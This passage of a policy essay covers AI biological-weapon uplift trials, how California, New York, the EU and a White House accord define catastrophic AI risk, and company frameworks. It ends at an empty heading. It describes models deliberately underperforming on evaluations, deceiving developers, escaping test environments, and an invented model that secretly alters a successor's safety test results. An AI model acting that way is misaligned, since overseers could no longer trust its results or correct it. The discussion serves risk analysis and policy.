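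Her account of secrecy, however, suggests a risk she doesn't dwell on. If hidden programs fail because they have to recruit people, keep them apart and choose loyal people over capable ones, a model that let one person do the work of several would reduce all of those problems. A company hosting the model might notice, but no one would be monitoring a model on the attacker's own computer. The failures of the 1990s are good evidence that money and published papers were not enough, but much weaker evidence about an attacker with an expert adviser available day and night, because no group had one.

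### Aum as the stock example

In their chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues move directly from the Tokyo subway attack to engineered pandemics. They count 15 countries that developed biological weapons in the twentieth century, but suggest that groups like Aum may be "a more significant risk". They don't mention in their account of the attack or their section on bioterrorism that Aum's biological attacks failed. They put the number of "seriously injured" at 5,800, far above Olson's total for all injuries. They also say the attack was meant to end the world, which was Asahara's larger ambition, and leave out the police raid.

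Nielsen (2025) uses Aum in the same way in *ASI existential risk*, where a "doomsday cultist" asks a superintelligent AI to design a virus and help release it. Nielsen calls the sect's chemical and biological programs "especially successful", though he adds that its attacks had limited success. The description is wrong about the biological program. His argument depends on this kind of failure, because he says that most people who want to end the world are not very competent and that AI could increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence".

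He also deliberately chose a story about misuse. He thinks many people dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible, and he wants them to worry about the power AI would give to people. In his case, at least, the emphasis on misuse came from an argument, and he used Aum to illustrate it.

The Sverdlovsk leak would illustrate a different danger, an accident in a government program. It killed more than twice as many people as the anthrax letters and Aum's attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo combined. The Soviet government had promised not to do such work, and it lied about what happened. Screening customers would not have prevented the leak. Outside inspections might have, and if the government had been required to report accidents, doctors would at least have known what they were treating. Hendrycks and colleagues do cover accidents, including Chernobyl and the possibility that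 an AI system leaks from its developer, but they treat them separately from malicious use.

An accident in a state program like the Soviet one could start an epidemic that no government wanted, and concern for their own population did not keep Soviet scientists from working on smallpox. There is still a reasonable case for concentrating on terrorists. A sect that wants the apocalypse lacks a government's reason to protect its own population from an epidemic. AI would also make more difference to a group with no experts than to a state that already employs thousands.

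## Tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons

The attacker described in most AI companies' safety frameworks resembles Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and a motive but too little biological skill. To find out whether a model could supply that skill, researchers give people who lack it a task, let some of them use the model, and compare how far each group gets. They call the difference uplift. Participants write plans, answer questions, or do laboratory work that stands in for making a weapon.

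### Turning an attacker into a number

By May 2025, six large developers had published thresholds for biological weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), most of these thresholds depend on whether a model would significantly help people with little scientific training to make or use such a weapon, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum is an industry body, and all six developers are members. Four of the thresholds differ as follows.

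| Company | Attacker | Comparison | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | "Material uplift", enough to produce and use a weapon reliably |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, funding and up to a year | Online resources as of 2023 | "Significantly assist" |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Not stated | "Significantly assist", with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties |
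| OpenAI (its "High" level) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat |

None of the four definitions specifies how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their judgment.

Whether a model crosses a company's threshold can depend on how the company measures uplift, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 volunteers with no training in biology each have a week to plan a harmless laboratory procedure. Half may use only a search engine, and the other half may also use a model. Graders who don't know which group wrote each plan find that 10 of the 100 searchers and 25 of the 100 model users wrote a workable one. The uplift is 2.5 times as a ratio, or 15 percentage points as a difference. A company with a threshold of three times would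 conclude that the model fell short, while one with a threshold of 10 points would conclude that the model had crossed it.

Now suppose that search engines start to include AI-written answers, and 20 of the searchers succeed. The model is as capable as before, but its uplift has dropped to 1.25 times. Some companies therefore compare their models with the tools available in a fixed year. Otherwise each new model might seem only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger kept growing.

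The number of volunteers also affects how reliable the result is. With ten people in each group, one person might succeed without the AI model and two or three with it, so a single person's luck could change the measured uplift from two times to three. Many real trials have been about that small.

### The studies of 2024

In January 2024, RAND published a trial in which small teams planned a biological attack, some with the help of a language model and some with only the internet. The report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), cites COVID-19 as an example of the damage that "even a moderate pandemic" can do. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, so any gap could easily have been chance. It concluded that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk of an attack. The key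 findings quoted in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* (2024) go a little further, describing the planning of such attacks as beyond what the models could assist with.

OpenAI released a larger study the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then the company's leading model. Everyone answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, which took most people about three hours. Experts graded the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale without knowing who had used the model.

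GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI had given only the biologists a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the study cannot show which group benefits more from the same model. OpenAI thought this version might help explain why its results looked slightly more worrying than RAND's.

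Walsh (2024) suggested in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that even OpenAI's modest conclusion might be overstated, because the participants had only shown that they could find information. Other critics thought OpenAI had understated its results by applying a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant. Both objections could be right, since a model that really helps people find information might still do little to help them make a weapon.

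Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial that year in which eight people tried some basic procedures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no uplift from AI. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people think, but eight people doing simple work could not settle that dispute.

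### The Virology Capabilities Test

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers more often question a model directly. The best-known set of questions for biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio published in 2025. It has 279 questions, most with images, about what might have gone wrong in a virology experiment. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which draw on practical experience that textbooks leave out.

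SecureBio also gave virologists questions from their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague. Their average score was 22.1 percent under strict marking, which required them to pick every true statement from a list and no false ones. Someone with a 75 percent chance of judging each of five statements correctly would get the whole question right only 24 percent of the time (0.75^5). The best model in the study did better than 94 percent of the virologists.

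The test involves no user, so it does not measure uplift. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports another model's score on the questions without images and lists other things the test does not measure, including whether the model would agree to help with something harmful and whether anyone could carry out its advice in a laboratory. A high score shows that a model has knowledge a novice lacks, but not that a novice could use it.

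### Claude Opus 4 and the protections of May 2025

When Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the Virology Capabilities Test was no longer much help in judging whether the model could help people make biological weapons, because the company's previous model had already scored above the virologists' average. So Anthropic relied partly on a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its protections removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

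People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42 percent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Anthropic had decided that anything up to 2.8 times was acceptable and that five times would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained at least one error that would make it fail, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

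The caution makes sense because the groups were small. Anthropic reported an average of 25 percent for the internet-only group, with a margin of 13 points either way. If that average had been 22 percent, the uplift would have been nearly 2.9 times.

Its other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but the model also made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan emphasized the planning trial, saying Opus 4 did significantly better in it than Google search or earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

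Anthropic's policy required the stricter ASL-3 protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not established that the model was far enough below it. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections and applied them as a precaution. The company designed the new filters to stop long, detailed help with a weapon and did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model, so that stealing the model's very large file would take a long time.

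That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as its first model with "High" biological capability. This too was a precaution, as the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

By July 2025, few developers had tested their models in trials with human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with such a trial, though it evidently left out OpenAI's study of GPT-4.

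### Answers and laboratory work

Shortly after the release of Opus 4, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed what eight developers had published about such tests. Question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a question set is reassuring but a high score proves little. Anthropic later called much the same problem a "zone of ambiguity".

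They also found the trials with people hard to interpret because companies publish so little about them. For example, Anthropic's upper threshold was five times the score of the internet-only group. That group scored 25 percent, so a model could reach the threshold only if its users scored 125 percent. The scale may have gone above 100, but Anthropic did not say. Some secrecy is justified, since the grading scheme for a weapons plan would be useful to an attacker, but it is harder to see how anyone could misuse the maximum score. Companies also have a reason to test lightly, because a worrying result creates more work for them.

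The skeptics' main objection is that written tests leave out hands-on skill. The tests also barely address how hard it is to get into a well-equipped laboratory unnoticed. Ho and Berg think the objection has some merit, but they doubt that hands-on skill matters as much as its strongest proponents believe. They conclude that the tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs build a biological weapon, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in acting.

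That is close to the developers' defense. Anthropic called its written trials "imperfect proxies" and described the danger as unlikely but very severe, since a virus can spread far beyond its first victims. It also said that laboratory materials had become cheaper and easier to get, so public safety depended more than before on attackers' lack of know-how. A model, unlike a website, can also answer when someone in the middle of a procedure asks what went wrong. On this view, a company should add protections once it can no longer rule the danger out, without waiting for proof.

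The argument for guarding against a risk that nobody can rule out is strongest when the protections have minor drawbacks. Anthropic's filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, which are small drawbacks compared with the harm of an epidemic. A long pause in development would be much harder to defend on those grounds, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in such cases less than a year later.

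### Novices on a screen and in a laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 show that results on written biology problems can differ greatly from results in the laboratory. In one, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some novices could use several leading models, and others could use only the internet. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the percentages differ by a factor of about 3.4.

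On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored 5.1 percent and those with models scored 27.7 percent, more than the virologists scored. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In one set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49 percent and novices using models scored 25 percent. Much of the novices' improvement on such tests may therefore come from passing on what a model wrote, which they can do without learning anything.

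Models made no clear difference on one long problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search for it, the step where a model might have helped most. They also found that about nine in ten people using models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, so the companies' refusals had done little to hold novices back.

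Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five tasks that stood in for producing a virus. Everyone received safety training and general tips on using language models, but no other instruction. The models had no filters against dangerous biology.

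Most forecasters got the result of this trial wrong. Only four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. Models did seem to help with parts of the work. For example, 69 percent of the people with models kept a batch of cells growing, compared with 55 percent of the others, and those with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced a novice's chances of success by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

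The top of that range is just under the 2.8 times that Anthropic had considered acceptable for Opus 4, but Anthropic's figure is based on grades for written plans, while the trial measured success in a laboratory. The trial also had less power to detect an effect than its designers intended, because they had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish and only 7 percent did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

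The participants' habits help explain the gap between the two studies. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because much of the work is easier to copy from a video than from a description. Models often gave wrong answers in a task that involved choosing the right pieces of DNA, and novices would have struggled to notice. Two in five never showed a model a picture of their work. Those who used the models more were not clearly more successful.

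This is the best evidence so far for the view Ben Ouagrham-Gormley formed from interviews with weapons scientists, but it supports only part of that view. The novices did better than expected at growing cells, a skill many people had thought must be learned from a teacher. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and split the work into separate tasks. But a determined group could spend more than eight weeks on the work, and would now have much better models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

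Other laboratory trials have been too small to add much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports one such pilot and proposes a stricter definition of uplift. Under that definition, a model provides "real uplift" only when it makes an untrained person competent at a complex task. Tripling a novice's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent would hardly count.

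### From novices to experts

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its best models as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It therefore kept its filters on and turned to the harder question of whether a model could help a team with some expertise make a new one. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that model's tests, Anthropic (2026) defined this second threshold by damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

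In one trial, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a procedure for producing a difficult virus already described in published work. Graders checked each procedure for 18 errors, any of which would have ruined it. The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and ten who used an earlier model averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 when it worked without a biologist.

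Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists try to plan a catastrophe with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. In biology, the imagined catastrophe had to be much worse than COVID-19. The typical rating was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave a 4, for advice that few people in the world could offer. Anthropic would have taken 4s from at least a third of the specialists as a sign that the model might have crossed the threshold. The specialists praised the model's ability to combine research from different fields, but it tended to suggest complicated plans rather than simple ones and seldom identified bad ideas.

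The threshold was vague. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, it already covered many models, because they gave such teams "significant help" by making them more productive in general. It revised the definition in May. The current version is stricter in that a model must be able to stand in for scarce experts, but easier to reach in that damage on the scale of COVID-19 is now enough. Because the definition changed, a finding that a model "falls short" can mean different things a few months apart.

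Anthropic has also become less confident in its findings. In June, it called the judgment for Mythos 5 "much less clear" than before, and thought that without its protections the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It decided "with some uncertainty" that a later version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this decision rested mostly on tests with human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three assessed chemical weapons. With so few experts, one or two ratings could change the outcome.

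### What tests for misalignment lack

These tests have faults, but they start from a known danger. Their designers can specify the attacker and what that person wants to make, and they can find graders who know how the work should be done. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts weapons and cyberattacks, which have historical precedents, with the risks of AI systems acting on their own, which are "entirely novel" and have no established methods of assessment. Someone testing for misalignment may not know which goal to look for or what the model would do to pursue it. The tester also has no obvious comparison group, because comparing results with and without the model would not measure its hidden goals.

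Uplift trials also assume that the model is not trying to distort the result. To avoid underestimating what a model can do, testers remove its protections, give it better tools and rewrite their instructions. These steps help if the model is refusing or has misunderstood, but they may not help if it is failing on purpose. A misaligned model might have a reason to do that in a biology test too, such as avoiding stricter controls. Ho and Berg's most reassuring result, a model that does badly on questions about viruses, is reassuring only if the model was trying to answer them correctly.

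## How laws and government agreements define catastrophic AI risk

Even without a reliable test for misalignment, lawmakers can require AI companies to look for it, explain how they would address it and report what they find. California did this in SB 53, a 2025 law, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union has a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, and in September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All four texts cover both misaligned models and misuse. A framework that four US senators proposed in 2024 came much closer to covering only misuse.

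The table sorts the harms in each text by whether a person would have to intend them.

| Text | Mainly misuse | Mainly misalignment | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Evading control; deceiving the developer | A cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN threats | Loss of control | Cyber offense; harmful manipulation |
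| White House Accord | Biosecurity and chemical threats | Poor alignment; hacking that nobody intended | Other cybersecurity risks |
| 2024 Senate framework | Biological, chemical and nuclear threats | None | Cyber threats |

### What counts as a catastrophe in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists several reasons for the law, including the concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

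The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
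- evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause mostly covers misuse, since it involves a model helping someone. But it doesn't mention motive, so deaths could still count if a model gave expert help to a secret state program and the germs leaked by accident, as they did at Sverdlovsk. The clause fits less well if a misaligned model makes a weapon by itself, although the clauses on crime and control would probably apply.

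The clause on crimes could cover both deliberate misuse and an AI agent's unprompted actions. A thief might tell an agent to rob banks and then stop watching it, or an agent might break into a company's computers while trying to finish an ordinary task. But the clause seems to leave out a hacker who directs a model step by step, because a human is overseeing it. If this hacker did $2 billion of damage without a CBRN weapon, and the model obeyed its user throughout, none of the clauses would clearly apply. California's definition therefore covers cyberattacks by an AI system acting alone better than cyberattacks by a person misusing one.

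The clause on evading control comes closest to describing misalignment. It doesn't require that anyone instructed the model to escape, though it could also apply if someone did.

The law excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Uplift trials make a similar comparison. Because the source can't be another such model, a company can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers.

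The California law's threshold of 50 is fairly low. An earlier draft set it at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The leak at Sverdlovsk would exceed the final figure, but the anthrax letters of 2001 would not. COVID-19's reported death toll is 140,000 times the threshold, so a company that planned only for a repeat of the pandemic would miss most of what the law covers.

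The law applies even if no one has died, because the definition concerns the risk of such an incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. But the law sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company that describes a weak approach and follows it may well comply.

### Models that deceive their developer

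California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Most of these incidents involve actual harm. For example, someone steals or tampers with a model and people are hurt, or a developer loses control of a model and it injures someone. Legislators narrowed the list while considering the bill, limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to another California State Assembly analysis.

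A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exemption for tests makes sense because researchers often try to make models deceive them to study how it happens, and they might do less of this if they had to report every success to a state office.

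The law also covers unreleased models. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another schedule it chooses.

These clauses are hard to explain as a response to terrorism. A chatbot that refuses every question about germs could still deceive the people training it, and the developer would have to report that deception if it met the conditions. This duty depends on the developer noticing the deception. SB 53 partly addresses that limit by protecting certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, since an engineer may know more than the company includes in its summaries.

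### New York's version

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking California's law.

The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) match California's almost word for word, including the 50-person threshold, the single-incident requirement, the clause on deceiving the developer and the odd treatment of a hacker who supervises a model.

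An early version of the bill required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could be "misused, modified, combined with other software" or used to create another model, in a way that would produce a critical risk. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced this with California's requirements, including the clause about models circumventing oversight. Its list of reasons mentions only "catastrophic risks", without California's reference to malicious uses and malfunctions. The omission makes little practical difference, because the duties depend on the definitions.

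The bigger differences are in how the law works. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has, so it can't delay the deadline by putting off the decision. Developers also need the state's agreement to change the three-month schedule for summaries of internal risks, whereas in California they only have to give notice. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is not much for companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

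### Europe's four risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they are doing so. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act. A group led by Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald wrote the Code's safety chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Bengio also signed the 2023 statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

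According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that sign must always assess four risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

The Code's description of CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks, but emphasizes making attacks easier for malicious people. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names misalignment as a possible cause. Its examples of cyber offense mostly involve misuse, but a model could also carry out an attack by itself. Harmful manipulation could come from a propagandist using a chatbot or from a model that manipulates people for its own purposes.

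In a statement quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the European Commission said that systemic risks include "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" and losing control of a model.

Signatories have to consider a model's "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The distinction matters more for misalignment than for misuse. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is already a concern because someone might ask it to, but if a model can copy itself to another server, the developer also needs to know whether it tends to do so.

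The Code goes further than the American state laws by requiring signatories to decide whether each risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, to keep reducing it until it is. Signatories still have a lot of say in what "acceptable" means, but they can't simply describe their approach, and the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that adequate precautions will often have to match the state of the art.

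### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name does not refer specifically to machines far more intelligent than people.

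The safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies has no casualty figure and no definition of catastrophe. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. It should also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks independently, and a board committee oversees them all.

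The document's terms on biological and chemical threats mostly cover misuse, while those on alignment and unintended hacking cover misalignment and are unusually direct for a government document. The mention of training matters because it extends the terms to a model before any customer can misuse it. The reported terms omit nuclear and radiological weapons, although nuclear war is one of the most common comparisons for AI risk.

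The wording on hacking clearly comes from AI's own recent failures. Mascellino notes that it followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models escaping their test environments, including four cases involving Claude. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also presents the accord as Washington's response to these failures. In this case, at least, politicians took misaligned behavior seriously without needing a disaster from another field.

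The accord is weak in other respects. It creates no new legal requirements, though it mentions that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start".

Much depends on how the companies carry out the accord. They have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and have set dates in January 2027 for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The standards will have to define "alignment" in terms an auditor can check, which is harder than auditing a filter that blocks questions about germs. If the standards are detailed on filters and vague on alignment, the accord could end up focusing on misuse despite its balanced wording.

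### Texts closer to misuse alone

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for what they called extreme AI risks. It covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, but not loss of control. Developers of the most powerful models would have needed a license before releasing them, and licensing officials would have considered only whether a model had enough protections against those four threats.

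The senators' proposal never became law, but it would have been much tougher than California's SB 53 on the dangers it covered, because the government could have stopped a release. SB 53 lists more dangers but lets the company decide whether to release. So a text that names misalignment doesn't necessarily protect people from it better than a narrower text protects them from misuse.

Government institutes that test AI models shifted their focus toward security in 2025. That February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The announcement understated the institute's interest in misalignment. Its researchers kept working on loss of control, and in July the institute announced a £15 million fund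 for alignment research.

The American change is clearer. In October 2024 President Biden had told the US AI Safety Institute to test at least two models, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. The institute was to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". The wider aim was to guard against deliberate misuse and accidents.

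In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The new remit also mentions covert, malicious behavior by AI systems, but in connection with systems made by foreign adversaries, so there are still people behind the hidden behavior. The word "demonstrable" may matter as much as the list, since it favors dangers that testers can already measure.

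### An attack and a corrupted test

Two invented cases show how these definitions work.

In one scenario, a novice uses a chatbot's advice to make and release a dangerous germ. The advice is as good as an expert's and is not available elsewhere. Eighty people become seriously ill or die.

In the other scenario, a company has an AI model help with the safety tests of its successor. Without being asked, the model alters the results so that the successor looks safer than it is, and nobody notices. The company releases the successor, and for two years no one is hurt. Then, over several months, a fault that the tests should have revealed kills four people in each of 20 hospitals, so the death toll is also 80.

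All the texts cover the novice's attack. It meets the California and New York definitions because it passes the threshold of 50 victims and the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. In Europe it falls under CBRN risk, which has no minimum number of victims. The White House Accord refers to biosecurity, and the senators' framework was written for cases like this one. The laws would have required the developer to consider such an attack beforehand, though they might not have prevented it.

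The corrupted tests are harder to classify. In California and New York, the company's framework should already have dealt with models that circumvent oversight. If the company discovered the tampering during the two quiet years, it might also have to report it as deception, since the successor's tests are part of how the company controls its models. It would have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. If it did not discover the tampering, it would have nothing to report, and its regular summaries could even be reassuring because they might rely on the altered results.

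The European Code does not require a death toll, and signatories must always assess the risk of losing control. However, the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only internally might fall outside them, depending on how regulators treat it. The successor would be covered once it was on sale, but the company would be assessing it with corrupted evidence. The reporting rules would not help much at first either. The law firm BCLP gives the examples of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which must be reported within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five. Altered test results that have harmed nobody are neither, unless regulators regard the tampering itself as a breach.

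The accord's written terms fit this case best. The companies have promised to monitor alignment during training and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the monitoring works. An auditor who reran some of the tests without the older model's help might find that the results didn't match. But the auditor would report to the company's board, and the accord provides no penalty if the board does nothing.

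The senators' framework would miss the tampering unless it affected the tests for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear threats. In that case, a government tester looking only for misuse could still uncover it. If the company's results showed the successor answering few questions about viruses correctly, and the government's own test showed it answering many, the tester would have reason to investigate the difference. This check would fail if the successor deliberately did badly on the government's test too.

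### What "single incident" does

The hospital deaths raise another problem in California and New York because neither state's law defines "incident". A court would have to decide whether to count each hospital as a separate incident or the tampering as the incident. All 80 deaths arise from the tampering, but the most at any one hospital is four, far below the threshold.

The same question affects the duty to report deception. A developer has to report deception only if it demonstrates a greater catastrophic risk, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a single incident. A company's lawyers could therefore argue that altered test results pointed to many small accidents instead of one large one, so the company had nothing to report. The wording allows this argument, although I would not expect a regulator to welcome it.

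A separate reporting clause might cover the hospital deaths, because it applies to any loss of control that causes even one death or injury. But the hospitals could presumably switch the successor off once they realized what was happening, so it was faulty, and perhaps misaligned, without being out of control.

Limiting the law to single incidents makes sense because, without some limit, unrelated accidents would add up to 50 serious injuries for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The law would then cover every popular product, not just catastrophes. The single-incident limit also fits many of the disasters people have in mind. The bombing of Hiroshima was plainly one incident, and so was the attack on the Tokyo subway, although it involved five trains. An epidemic that began with one release would probably count as one too, however far it spread.

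It works less well for harm that builds up. Suppose an AI agent steals $20 million from each of 100 companies. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each theft is only a fiftieth of the threshold. This can happen through misuse as easily as through misalignment, since a criminal could have directed the agent. The problem is more likely with misalignment, though, because many customers may be using copies of the same model. One fault from its training could then cause small harms in thousands of places without anyone coordinating them.

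Lawmakers could avoid some of this by counting harms together only when they come from the same fault in the same model. The hospital deaths would then pass the threshold without a year's worth of ordinary accidents also qualifying. Tracing the cause of each death is difficult with AI models, but investigators would have to do much of that work anyway to establish whether the model had contributed.

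California has no scheduled review that would consider such a change. Its Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits that review to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. Starting in 2028, New York's new office can use its annual report to recommend updates to any part of the RAISE Act, including the definition of catastrophic risk.

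## How AI companies divide their rules between misuse and misalignment

California and New York make large AI developers publish a safety framework but leave most of its contents to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before those laws existed, and all three now list dangers from misaligned models as well as from people who misuse models. Under these frameworks, a company that thinks its model could help someone make a biological weapon has to protect the model before releasing it, while a company that thinks its model might be misaligned mostly has to investigate and report. In 2026, after several models had escaped from tests, the companies began to do more about misalignment than their frameworks required.

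### What each company lists

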